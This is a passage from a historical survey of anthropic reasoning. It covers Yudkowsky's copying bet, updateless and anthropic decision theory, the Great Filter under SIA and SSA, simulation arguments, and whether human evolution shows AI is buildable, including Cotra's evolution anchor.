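| Heads | 18 | 2 | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12 |
| Tails | 2 | 18 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 |

Having seen green, you put 90% on heads, and the bet looks good:

0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = +$5.60

Before the experiment, you put 50% on heads, and a plan to say yes on seeing green looks terrible:

0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = −$20

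You know in advance that some copies will see green, and exactly what they will then think. Yet if you could, you would bind them beforehand to refuse a bet that each of them will want to accept.

Yudkowsky first suspected that the conflict came from adding up the gains of friends in green rooms, whose number varied. To test this, he tried a version with an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If everyone in a green room says yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. An agent in a green room expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips. Before it sees its room, it expects a change of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the conflict remains even though the agent does not care about its copies.

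Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of responsibility for the joint decision, which is one-eighteenth on heads and one-half on tails. Yudkowsky at first disliked the idea ("Ewwww"). For the money bet it gives 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so the copies refuse, as they should. The shares exactly cancel the shift in the probability of heads from 50% to 90%.

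A commenter called Psy-Kosh then removed the copying. Twenty ordinary people agree on a strategy together, and each draws a marble from a bucket. If a coin lands heads, the bucket holds eighteen green marbles and two red ones, and if it lands tails, the reverse. The people with green marbles have to agree on the bet. Anyone who draws green should certainly be 90% confident that most of the marbles are green, yet the group should still refuse the bet. Yudkowsky called this "an extremely good point". The trouble therefore does not come from reasoning about one's own existence. The bet takes place once however the coin lands, but eighteen people consider it on heads and only two on tails. Because each of them treats it as a private bet, the group gives heads nine times the weight it should have.

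Staying at 50% after seeing green does not solve the problem either. In *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma*, a later LessWrong discussion, one critic pointed to a version where each copy in a green room bets only for itself, winning 1 on heads and losing 3 on tails. At 50%, each would refuse, since its expected gain is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. But beforehand you would want them all to accept, because their expected total gain is 0.5 × 18 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 6. So the copies have to act as though the probability were 50% in the joint bet and 90% in the private ones.

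### Updateless decision theory

Earlier in 2009 Dai had brought his idea from the Extropians list to LessWrong as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT considers every plan of the form "if I see this, I will do that", works out what would happen if all its copies in all the possible worlds followed the plan, and chooses the plan with the best expected result. It calculates that result with its original probabilities for the possible worlds, which it does not revise when it sees something new. Colour still matters, because a plan can prescribe different actions for green and red.

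In the joint bet, a plan to say yes in a green room is worth −$20 and a plan to say no is worth nothing, so the agent says no. In the private bets, the plan to say yes is worth $6 and the plan to say no is still worth nothing, so the agent says yes. It never has to decide whether the probability of heads in a green room is "really" 50% or 90%, and it never wishes it had committed to a plan in advance.

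For an agent that cares about all its copies, this is a strong argument. Yudkowsky found arguments of this type "pretty damned compelling", but if observers should never update on the fact that they exist in a particular situation, he did not see how they could rule out being Boltzmann brains. Dai answered that the question has no meaning for an agent using UDT, because the agent is all its copies at once, including the Boltzmann brains. But nearly everything it can affect depends on the choices of the ordinary copies.

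Dai also applied UDT to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is sure that the theory of physics implying more people is true before anyone has tested it. In Dai's version, a cheap experiment can decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many people as the other. Everyone makes the same choice. If they all skip the experiment, a trillion people each save a dollar if the larger-population theory is true for every one person who dies if it is false. Whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question about how to weigh small savings for many people against deaths. Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones.

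Some forum members did not think this was progress. One wrote that UDT mostly hid the problem. He argued that somebody who went through many rounds of copying would see heads with some frequency, and that a theory ought to predict that frequency. Another called UDT a mere restatement of the demand for consistency. These criticisms are fair if the aim is to predict what one will see, but they have less force if the aim is to choose well, as it was in Yudkowsky's bet.

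### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong of FHI developed the most systematic version of this approach, anthropic decision theory (ADT), and had written a technical report on it by 2012. His fuller account, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), builds ADT from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in philosophy.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed tails? SSA gives one-half, because she was sure to wake either way. SIA gives two-thirds, because two of the three possible awakenings happen if the coin lands tails.

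Armstrong asks instead how much she should pay for a coupon. At every awakening, the researchers offer Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, at a price of £x. All her awakenings will lead to the same choice. Suppose she gives all her winnings to a cause, so that only the total matters. On tails she buys two coupons and makes 2(1 − x), and on heads she buys one and loses x:

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

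This is positive as long as the price is below two-thirds of a pound, so she bets just as a believer in SIA would. Now suppose she treats the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as two people and cares about their average gain. On tails the average is 1 − x, however many of them buy:

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

She will now pay only up to 50p, as a believer in SSA would. The coin has a probability of one-half in both calculations.

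These results depend on Beauty being able to commit on Sunday to a choice she will make later. Some versions of the puzzle have no earlier point at which to commit, because one person is created on heads and two on tails. For these cases, Armstrong adds the principle that agents who face the same choices with the same consequences should decide alike, however they came to face them.

Selfish copies need a further principle, and their answer depends on what "selfish" means. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, each with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she doesn't count a loss that falls on Snow White in a world without Beauty. Her expected gain at price x is then ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she will pay up to 67p. If she regards whoever wakes up on heads as herself, her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she will pay up to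 50p.

SSA's reference class also has a counterpart here, the group whose average welfare Beauty cares about. The price she will pay depends on the group's size. It is 50p if she is alone in the group, about 65p if there are ten other people, and close to 67p if there are very many. The question of who counts as an observer like her has become a question of whom she cares about. This is a hard but ordinary ethical question, and two people can answer it differently without either being wrong about the coin.

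Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. The long-run frequency of tails is one-half if you count experiments and two-thirds if you count awakenings. Betting arguments cannot settle which to use, because their result depends on how much the copies value one another. Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, also thinks updateless theories can help with bets like Yudkowsky's, but he cautions against abandoning the idea of justified beliefs.

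### The doomsday argument as a bet

The doomsday argument relies on SSA, so it ought to affect Armstrong's agents who care about averages. He tests this with two coupons. One pays £1 if an event X happens, which would guarantee that humanity survives and becomes very numerous. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event Y happens, which has the same probability, p, as X. The total number of humans who ever live will be Ω if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it doesn't.

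A pound adds 1/Ω to average welfare in a large population and 1/ω in a small one. The X coupon pays only when the population is large, so it is worth p/Ω. The Y coupon may pay in either case, so it is worth p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

With the first section's figures (p = 90%, Ω = 200 trillion and ω = 200 billion), the Y coupon is worth about 101 times as much as the X coupon. Someone who accepted the doomsday argument would value the coupons in the same ratio, because they would give Y a probability of 90% and X about 0.9%. An observer therefore could not tell the average-minded buyer from someone who expects humanity to end early.

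Although she believes that X has a 90% chance, she prefers the Y coupon because a pound raises average welfare more in a small population. A buyer who cares about total welfare values the two coupons equally. Armstrong calls the preference a quirk of caring about averages and concludes that the doomsday argument gives us no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

People who accept SSA can object that Armstrong tells them which coupon to buy when they wanted to know how likely humanity is to die out. His calculation starts from the ordinary probability of X, so it cannot show that this was the right probability to use after learning one's birth rank. It does show that someone can bet as if doom were likely without believing that it is. When someone decides how hard to work against extinction based on the total number of lives at stake, ADT removes the doomsday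 shift, as SIA does.

### Why AI researchers cared

Many participants in these discussions wanted to know how an ideal artificial agent should reason. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on that question. An AI can be copied and paused, and can perhaps rewrite its own code, so puzzles about twenty identical agents in coloured rooms were closer to a design problem for an AI than for a human. An AI that updated on seeing green and could foresee the result would have a reason to change itself so that it no longer updated. Its designers would then not know which rule it would end up following.

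Dai thought this explained why philosophers had not reached the same theories. He suggested that philosophers were asking what humans should believe, while people on LessWrong assumed an AI that could modify itself. Yudkowsky described his puzzle to a colleague, Marcello, who replied that they didn't want to build conscious AIs, so of course they didn't want their AIs to use anthropic reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that if you wouldn't want to build an AI that reasons this way, perhaps you should not reason this way either.

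Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and of functional decision theory, a related theory from MIRI, and he thanks MIRI researchers and LessWrong members for their help. Effective altruists also adopted the practice of choosing for all one's copies. Tomasik (2016), in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, used it to question whether the far future should take priority.

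This work was relevant to how to design an artificial agent and to whether anthropic arguments should change estimates of extinction risk. On the second question, the decision approach mostly favoured going back to ordinary evidence. None of the work produced an estimate of the risk from AI.

### What the decision approach leaves open

Identical copies are sure to decide alike, but slightly different agents may not. ADT handles some of these cases through what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. An ADT agent accepts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given the linking and the ordinary probabilities.

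Suppose each awakened Beauty has an even chance of liking the colour of the coupon enough to value it at 5p extra. At prices below 67p or above 72p, both can safely assume that they will choose alike. Between those prices they can't, because if they did, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, and the assumption would be false.

A more serious difficulty is that agents with different aims may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating. This makes the problem a negotiation. Armstrong offers no way to settle it, and says that ADT is incomplete without an agreed method of division. The difficulty does not arise with the doomsday coupons, which have only one buyer, but it is harder to avoid in the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Armstrong's treatment, a philosopher who cares about everyone's total welfare will bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one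 on the larger universe, because a trillion trillion philosophers there make the same bet and all of them win. A selfish philosopher will bet only at even odds. The choices of the selfish and altruistic philosophers are not linked, so the altruists can count only the winnings of those who share their aims.

The theories also do not specify what agents should value. A commenter discussing *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, a formal model of UDT, wrote that an agent's values are part of the problem and that a decision theory is not meant to constrain them. That is reasonable, but it leaves most of the disagreement unresolved, because someone undecided between total and average welfare is unsure how to bet, much as someone undecided between SIA and SSA was before.

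Other writers deny that an agent must avoid conflict with its earlier plans. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) takes this position. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you treat your own choice as evidence about what your copies will choose. Someone who uses EDT and also updates to 90% on seeing green will accept Yudkowsky's joint bet and expect $5.60, although beforehand they would have paid to prevent it. The post argues that SIA has its own justification as a rule for belief, so clashing with a decision theory is not enough to refute it. It also questions why people are so confident that the combination "doesn't work". A commenter replied that agents who foresaw such clashes would change themselves to stop updating, so most agents in the universe would descend from agents that had made this change. This is a prediction about which agents will be common, and it does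 not show that the others have false beliefs.

SSA and SIA both break down when the number of observers is infinite, but ADT still works if there are only finitely many options or if the agent's utility has an upper limit.

In a comment under the trilemma post, Dai had wondered whether the same people would still be puzzling over copied minds twelve years later. In 2021, just after the twelve years had passed, a reader asked him what he thought now. Dai replied that he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem. He thought it better to spend his time reducing existential risk, so that people would still be around to solve it.

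## What the empty sky and human evolution were taken to say about AI, 2010 to 2021

While some people on LessWrong were turning anthropic puzzles into questions about what to choose, others kept using SSA and SIA to work out what is probably true, and from 2010 they applied the two rules to AI. Some asked whether the absence of visible aliens means that civilisations like ours usually come to a bad end, perhaps because of the machines they build. Others asked whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers will be able to build something equally intelligent.

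### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson's idea of a Great Filter starts from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, although our galaxy has well over a hundred billion stars, many of them old enough for one to have arisen there and spread. He argued that there must be one or more very improbable steps between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. Life might hardly ever begin, or it might begin often but hardly ever become intelligent, or intelligent species might be common but almost always die out or stay at home. If the improbable steps are behind us, we have been lucky and may have a long future. If they lie ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails to spread, and we should expect to fail too.

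The empty sky alone is weak evidence about where the filter lies. Xu cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and colleagues that scientific uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, so life may easily be rare enough to explain the silence by itself. A LessWrong commenter illustrated the point with rough starting probabilities: 20% that intelligent life is common and visible, 5% that it is common but hidden, 5% that it is common but prone to destroying itself, and 70% that it is rare. Looking at the sky rules out the first possibility. Rescaling the remaining 80% to 100% raises the probability that intelligent life is rare from 70% to 87.5%, but raises the probability of widespread self-destruction only from 5% to 6.25%.

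### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

SIA changes this result. Katja Grace (2010) pointed out in *SIA doomsday*, a post on her blog, that many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late than if it comes early. Since SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our situation, it makes a late filter more likely. In the commenter's example, the probability of rare life falls from 87.5% to almost zero, and hidden life and self-destruction rise to about 50% each.

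Grace illustrated the argument with a diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. That makes five civilisations like ours, three of them with the filter still ahead. If the worlds were equally likely initially, SIA raises the probability of the late filter from 1/3 to 3/5.

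With realistic numbers the shift is much larger. Xu uses a model with two steps, the chance that a star develops a civilisation like ours and the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand between galaxies. The empty sky limits the product of the two. Suppose it is about 10^-10, or one in ten billion. Many combinations give that product, including these three:

| Chance that a star develops a civilisation like ours | Chance that such a civilisation expands | Civilisations like ours per trillion stars | Expanding civilisations per trillion stars |
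|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10^-2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10^-5 | 10^-5 | 10 million | 100 |
| 10^-2 | 10^-8 | 10 billion | 100 |

The number of expanding civilisations is the same in every row, so the sky should look much the same. But there are 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours when the first chance is 10^-2 as when it is 10^-5, so SIA favours 10^-2 by 1,000 to 1. Someone who initially thought those two rows equally likely would become 99.9% confident that a civilisation at our stage has only one chance in a hundred million of expanding.

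Xu also considers someone who starts with no idea of the first chance and spreads their probability evenly over the ten orders of magnitude from 10^-10 to 1. SIA then moves about 90% of the probability to values above one in ten. The empty sky limits this shift, because with so many civilisations nearby we would probably have noticed one. SIA therefore raises the first chance only until an empty galaxy would be very surprising.

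Grace thought the shift could overwhelm even extreme confidence in an early filter. Suppose the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, and you give a one-in-a-billion chance that half of it lies ahead. Otherwise, you expect the remaining part to be no worse than a factor of ten. A world with half its filter ahead has at least ten billion times as many civilisations at our stage as a world with a factor of ten ahead. Multiplying that ratio by your one in a billion gives odds of at least ten to one that half the filter lies ahead.

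In 2021 the physicist Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a similar example, which Xu quotes. Two equally convincing lectures leave you undecided whether ambitious civilisations can expand at about a tenth or nine-tenths of the speed of light. Faster expansion fills space sooner and leaves less room for civilisations like ours to arise. At the slower speed, about 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours could have arisen by now. Under SIA, you should therefore be 99.9% sure of the slower speed, even though you have learned nothing more about spacecraft.

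SIA cancels the doomsday argument, but nothing cancels the boost it gives to a late filter, since nobody knows humanity's place in the order of all civilisations. This was awkward for Hanson, who had relied on SIA since 1998 and had even suggested in 2008 that it helped to explain why time seems to run in one direction. He accepted Grace's argument in *Very Bad News* (2010), writing, "Alas I now drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk". He gave no figure, but said he was now far more eager to improve refuges, places where some people might survive a disaster. That November he added that if even a tenth of the filter, counted in orders of magnitude, still lies ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is below 1%. In that case, either we will probably not survive long enough to start one, or we will almost certainly keep choosing to stop anyone from leaving.

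Grace also wrote a thesis in which she applied three rules for anthropic reasoning to the filter. She found that all of them made extinction more likely than people had thought, though SSA gave different results for some settings of her model. In her abstract, reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), she acknowledges that at most one of the rules can be correct. The statistician Radford Neal has proposed a rule that avoids SIA but has similar effects. Under his rule, you update on the fact that somebody with exactly your memories exists, which is more likely if there are more civilisations. Xu objects that this works only if exact duplicates of you are rare, while the rule strongly favours worlds with many of them.

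Stuart Armstrong accepted Grace's argument when he first heard it, then decided that it did not work in that form. One of his objections was that an empty sky is evidence of a filter only if other civilisations have had time to fill it. If humans had appeared within a few years of the galaxy's formation, the empty sky would need no explanation. SIA might therefore favour a galaxy in which many civilisations reach our stage at about the same time and none of them is doomed. But unless there is some reason for civilisations to arrive together, the galaxy's great age leaves Grace's argument largely intact. Another critic, in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, later withdrew the objection and concluded that the argument works.

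### Why hostile AI is a poor candidate for the filter

If the filter is ahead of us, a badly designed superintelligence seems an obvious candidate, and Bostrom included AI in a list of possible filters. But in November 2010 Grace pointed out that a disaster can explain the empty sky only if nothing visible spreads through space afterwards. An AI that destroyed its makers and used their planet for its own purposes would have reason to use other planets too. We would then expect to see signs of machines instead of aliens, or the machines would have reached Earth before humans evolved.

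In the two-step model, the limit on expansion applies to machines as well as to their makers. If one star in a hundred develops a civilisation like ours, only about one in a hundred million of those civilisations can give rise to anything that spreads. Someone who accepts Grace's argument should be less worried about an AI that takes over the universe, and more worried about disasters that astronomers could not see from far away. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also attribute to Grace the argument that the filter and SIA together should make us doubt that AI capable of interstellar travel is possible, because AI might overcome obstacles to such travel that stop its makers.

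One participant in the LessWrong exchange compared AI with a physics experiment that destroys everything around it in a sphere growing at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If civilisations regularly ended this way, astronomers would notice the effect on the nearby stars. Runaway nanotechnology that ruined a single planet would be much harder to spot. The commenter who had supplied the percentages agreed, but said that without SIA the empty sky is much weaker evidence of any late filter, because intelligent life may be rare.

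The argument has other limits. A hostile AI might stay on one planet or hide. A wave of machines travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from it, so almost every civilisation it had not yet reached would see an empty sky.

The argument also does not show that AI is safe. If the improbable steps are behind us, there may be no other civilisations within sight, so the silence is not evidence about what happens when a civilisation builds a superintelligence. AI could be very likely to destroy us without being the Great Filter. The argument removes only one reason to expect this, the idea that the filter must be ahead of us and is most likely AI.

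### How simulations reverse Grace's conclusion

Grace's calculation counts only the observers at our stage who evolved on planets. In 2021 Xu, working from interviews with Carl Shulman, showed what happens when simulated people are counted too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, paid for the work, though the post did not represent its views. (The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving.)

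If Bostrom's simulation argument is right about what computers could do, a civilisation that spread between galaxies could simulate enormous numbers of people who seem to be in our situation. SIA favours worlds with such civilisations because they contain far more of these people than worlds where every civilisation fails early. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would produce a trillion times as many of them per galaxy as Grace's late-filter scenario does. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's scenario by a trillion to one, other things being equal.

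Doubts about simulation make little difference. Even if you gave only a one-in-a-million chance that simulated people are possible and conscious, odds of a trillion to one would still leave you at a million to one in favour of simulation. Xu argues that anyone who lets SIA override ordinary evidence about the filter must, to be consistent, let it do so here too.

In this version SIA favours a universe where expanding civilisations have claimed nearly all the available matter and used it for computing. About one such civilisation per reachable region is enough, since more would hardly increase the number of simulations once the matter is claimed. SIA therefore implies that we are almost certainly simulated, but not that civilisations in the unsimulated universe usually face a late filter. Shulman and Bostrom made much the same argument in 2012. Xu does not endorse SIA, and thinks that anthropic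 decision theory is better at avoiding "self-destructive anthropic confusions".

A reader replied that this does not remove the bad news for us. If we are not simulated, the simulated people drop out of the calculation and Grace's argument returns unchanged. If we are simulated, we should still not expect to spread, because simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one like ours, so most simulations of people in our position would presumably end before then. On this view, simulations are one way for the late filter to happen. The reply seems right about our chance of colonising space, but it gives no reason to think that hostile AI is what will stop us.

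### Evolution as evidence that engineers can build intelligence

People also used anthropic reasoning to judge how hard AI is to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued since the 1970s that the existence of intelligent animals should give us confidence that we can make intelligent machines, just as birds and insects showed that flight was possible. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, we can probably build human-level AI before long.

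Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. One is to conclude that intelligence cannot be an extremely difficult problem if blind evolution solved it, so clever engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. This version needs an independent reason to be optimistic about engineers. The other is to run an artificial version of evolution on computers until it produces intelligence, which requires computers fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection.

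Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, and multiplying by ten to cover other animals makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating them would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be. (The lower figure looks too small, since the estimate's inputs multiply out to about 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. A designer could certainly do better than nature, for example by not wasting effort on resistance to parasites, but they could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

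Even this estimate assumes that one planet was enough. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might need so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. As in Bostrom's telepathic survey, every civilisation would report the same thing in both cases, that intelligence evolved on its planet. In the second case, repeating Earth's evolution on a computer would almost certainly fail, and you might have to repeat it for an unimaginable number of planets.

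Whether our evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily therefore depends on the anthropic rule. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, it is no evidence for either case. Under SIA, it is overwhelming evidence for the easy case, in which 10^1000 times as many planets would produce people like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, even if all other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a user of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. They recognise that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation, as people do to the Presumptuous Philosopher.

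But SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. If it evolved very easily, it would usually appear sooner, and fewer civilisations would be on a planet as old as ours. If civilisations were very common, one might also have reached Earth before us. When simulated observers are counted, SIA only requires intelligence to be common enough for advanced civilisations to claim most of the available resources. SIA also supports the feasibility of AI more directly, because advanced AI would make large simulations easier to run.

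### Evidence that the selection effect does not hide

Users of SSA have to look at the details of evolution. Our existence guarantees that every innovation our ancestors needed happened at least once on Earth, but not that any innovation happened twice or on another branch of the tree of life. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, bats' ability to find their way by sound, which humans did not need in order to evolve. If you think it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1% of comparable planets and that it appears on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

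Intelligence has evolved on several branches. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another example. Evolving this level of intelligence from the worm therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

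There are several gaps in this evidence:

- Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. Animals have evolved many kinds of eye, for example, but all of them use a family of proteins that their common ancestor already had.
- Octopus or crow intelligence may work in a way that does not extend to human level, much as a chess program cannot easily learn to do anything else.
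- No other species has reached human level. This may not be strong evidence that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there tends to take over the planet, and humans have outlasted all their closest relatives.

In slides that MIRI published, Shulman listed three possibilities that remain under SSA. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from an ancestor with a nervous system, there may be a hard step between animals like crows or chimpanzees and humans, or our distant ancestor may have been lucky enough to have a type of brain that was easy to extend.

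The timing of evolution narrows this down further. Carter had argued that intelligence on Earth probably depended on a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson used a story about locks to explain how such steps look in hindsight. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the easiest takes a hundredth of an hour, and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before, so the last takes 100 hours. If you hear only about the people who succeed, the three hardest locks all seem to have taken about the same time, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours each, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. The time left over is typically about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

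The times therefore do not show how hard each hard step was, but they do limit how many there were. The chance of getting through n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Suppose Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years in all, and intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves at some point in that window, the share where it appears at least as early as it did here is:

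(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

With seven hard steps the share is 21%, as Hanson calculated. It falls to about 1% with twenty steps and about one in five billion with a hundred. Hundreds of lucky steps are therefore very unlikely, and so is a long run of luck that steadily sped up evolution.

The same reasoning makes it improbable that more than one hard step fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last was just completed, the chance that any of the other four fell in that period is about half a percent. One hard step could still have fallen in those 6 million years, and it could have been extremely hard.

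Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not defeat the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption (SIA) supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". The support under SSA is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which may be the important period for AI because engineers do not have to recreate the cell. But the late appearance of humans, which Carter pointed out, is still evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, and the enormous amount of computation needed to replicate evolution is a problem under either assumption.

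### Cotra's forecast and the computation done by evolution

The evolutionary argument reached a much larger audience through a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated when companies could afford the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra treated the human brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She gave six answers, which she called biological anchors. One counts the computation in a human lifetime. The largest, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation done by animals' brains since the first neurons.

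She multiplies three figures. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. A typical ancestor was probably something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The product is 10^41 operations.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%. She thought there was an 80% chance that less computation would be enough, and a 10% chance that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little with the methods of 2020. For her forecast, she assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

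Cotra's discussion of the evolution anchor does not mention the selection effect. She considers several ways she might have underestimated how much computation evolution did, such as leaving out whatever came before true neurons, but not that Earth may have been lucky. If intelligence arises on only one living planet in a million, 10^41 operations would usually not produce it.

Ege Erdil later raised this problem on LessWrong and proposed a way to limit it using hard steps. Suppose a planet has only one chance in 10^20 of producing intelligence in the time available. With ten hard steps, the chance grows with the tenth power of time, so a run 100 times as long would make success likely, and the correction is only two orders of magnitude. With two hard steps it is ten orders of magnitude, and with one it is twenty. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja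 and Schmidt (2023) estimated that Erdil's anthropic criticism could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to as much as 10^47.

This would have made Cotra's forecast only slightly more cautious. It would have moved some of the 10% on the evolution anchor to the possibility that more computation was needed, and left most of the remaining 80% alone. She also had evidence that could not be distorted by luck in Earth's past. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations, which she estimated was less than one second's worth of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than nature, the program should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish.

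### What AI progress has settled by 2026

Progress in AI has since answered much of the question directly. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom, but finds that her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Most people in the debate now expect it between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on such sets, thought the proof might belong in "The Book", Erdős's name for God's collection of perfect proofs. Companies trained these systems with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations.

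The selection effect does not weaken the evidence from working AI systems. We were bound to find that we had evolved, but not that neural networks can prove theorems, so in this respect a working AI system is like echolocation in Shulman and Bostrom's example. Researchers can now test whether machines can do a certain kind of intellectual work, and have much less need to argue from evolution. For abilities that machines still lack, the human brain remains proof that a physical system can have them, but its evolutionary history is not a reliable guide to how hard they are to build.

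The selection effect still matters for estimates of how often intelligence evolves. Today's AI systems learn largely from text and other data that humans produced, so their success does not show that intelligence would evolve easily from microbes. Their success therefore does little to settle whether the improbable steps in the Great Filter are behind us.

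## Whether living in a simulation lowers the value of long-term work, 2001 to 2018

Living in a simulation may change what is worth doing. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and much of its appeal comes from how many people that future could contain. Tomasik uses an estimate by Bostrom of around 10^52 people. If that is right, even a tiny improvement in their prospects seems to matter more than anything we could do for people alive today. But if we live in a simulation that somebody could switch off, there may be no long-term future here to improve.

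### Living for today

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, drew practical advice from this possibility. When Hanson announced the essay to the Extropians, he wrote that he had never seen anyone take the idea seriously enough to ask how one should live. (Hal Finney looked through his old files and found that another member had raised a similar question on the list in 1996.)

Hanson assumed ordinary human preferences, such as wanting a long life for oneself and for others. He argued that your decisions should reflect an average over all the worlds you might live in, weighted by how likely each one is, so even a small chance of living in a simulation should slightly affect what you do. If few simulations run through all of human history, that possibility makes your world more likely to end soon. Other things being equal, you should then care less about your own future and humanity's,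 and "live more for today". The argument doesn't require knowing how long a typical simulation lasts.

Hanson's example is a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, ordered by someone in the future who wants to attend. It might last one night and include only the people in the building. A simulated guest would then have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the guest would never retire and no one in Ethiopia would be simulated. By the same reasoning, Hanson advised being entertaining, trying to take part in pivotal events, and keeping any nearby famous people interested, since the person who ordered the simulation may be playing one of them.

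Other Extropians doubted that anyone could know enough about the simulators to give such advice. In an exchange with Hanson, Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and complained that everything depended on what the simulators wanted. Robert Bradbury, in another exchange with Hanson, suggested that the simulators might want to learn how civilisations cope with the arrival of superhuman AI, which would be a reason to keep a simulation running past that point. Bostrom thought an early end more likely. He replied to Hanson that simulators would probably often stop a simulation once its inhabitants became posthuman, because it would then take a lot of computing power to run. He concluded that the best we could hope for was that advanced civilisations almost never want to simulate their ancestors.

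Hanson had tried to answer the point about motives by reasoning from the simulations people make now, though he admitted that this was only a rough guide. He expected most future simulations to be for entertainment.

### The leverage penalty

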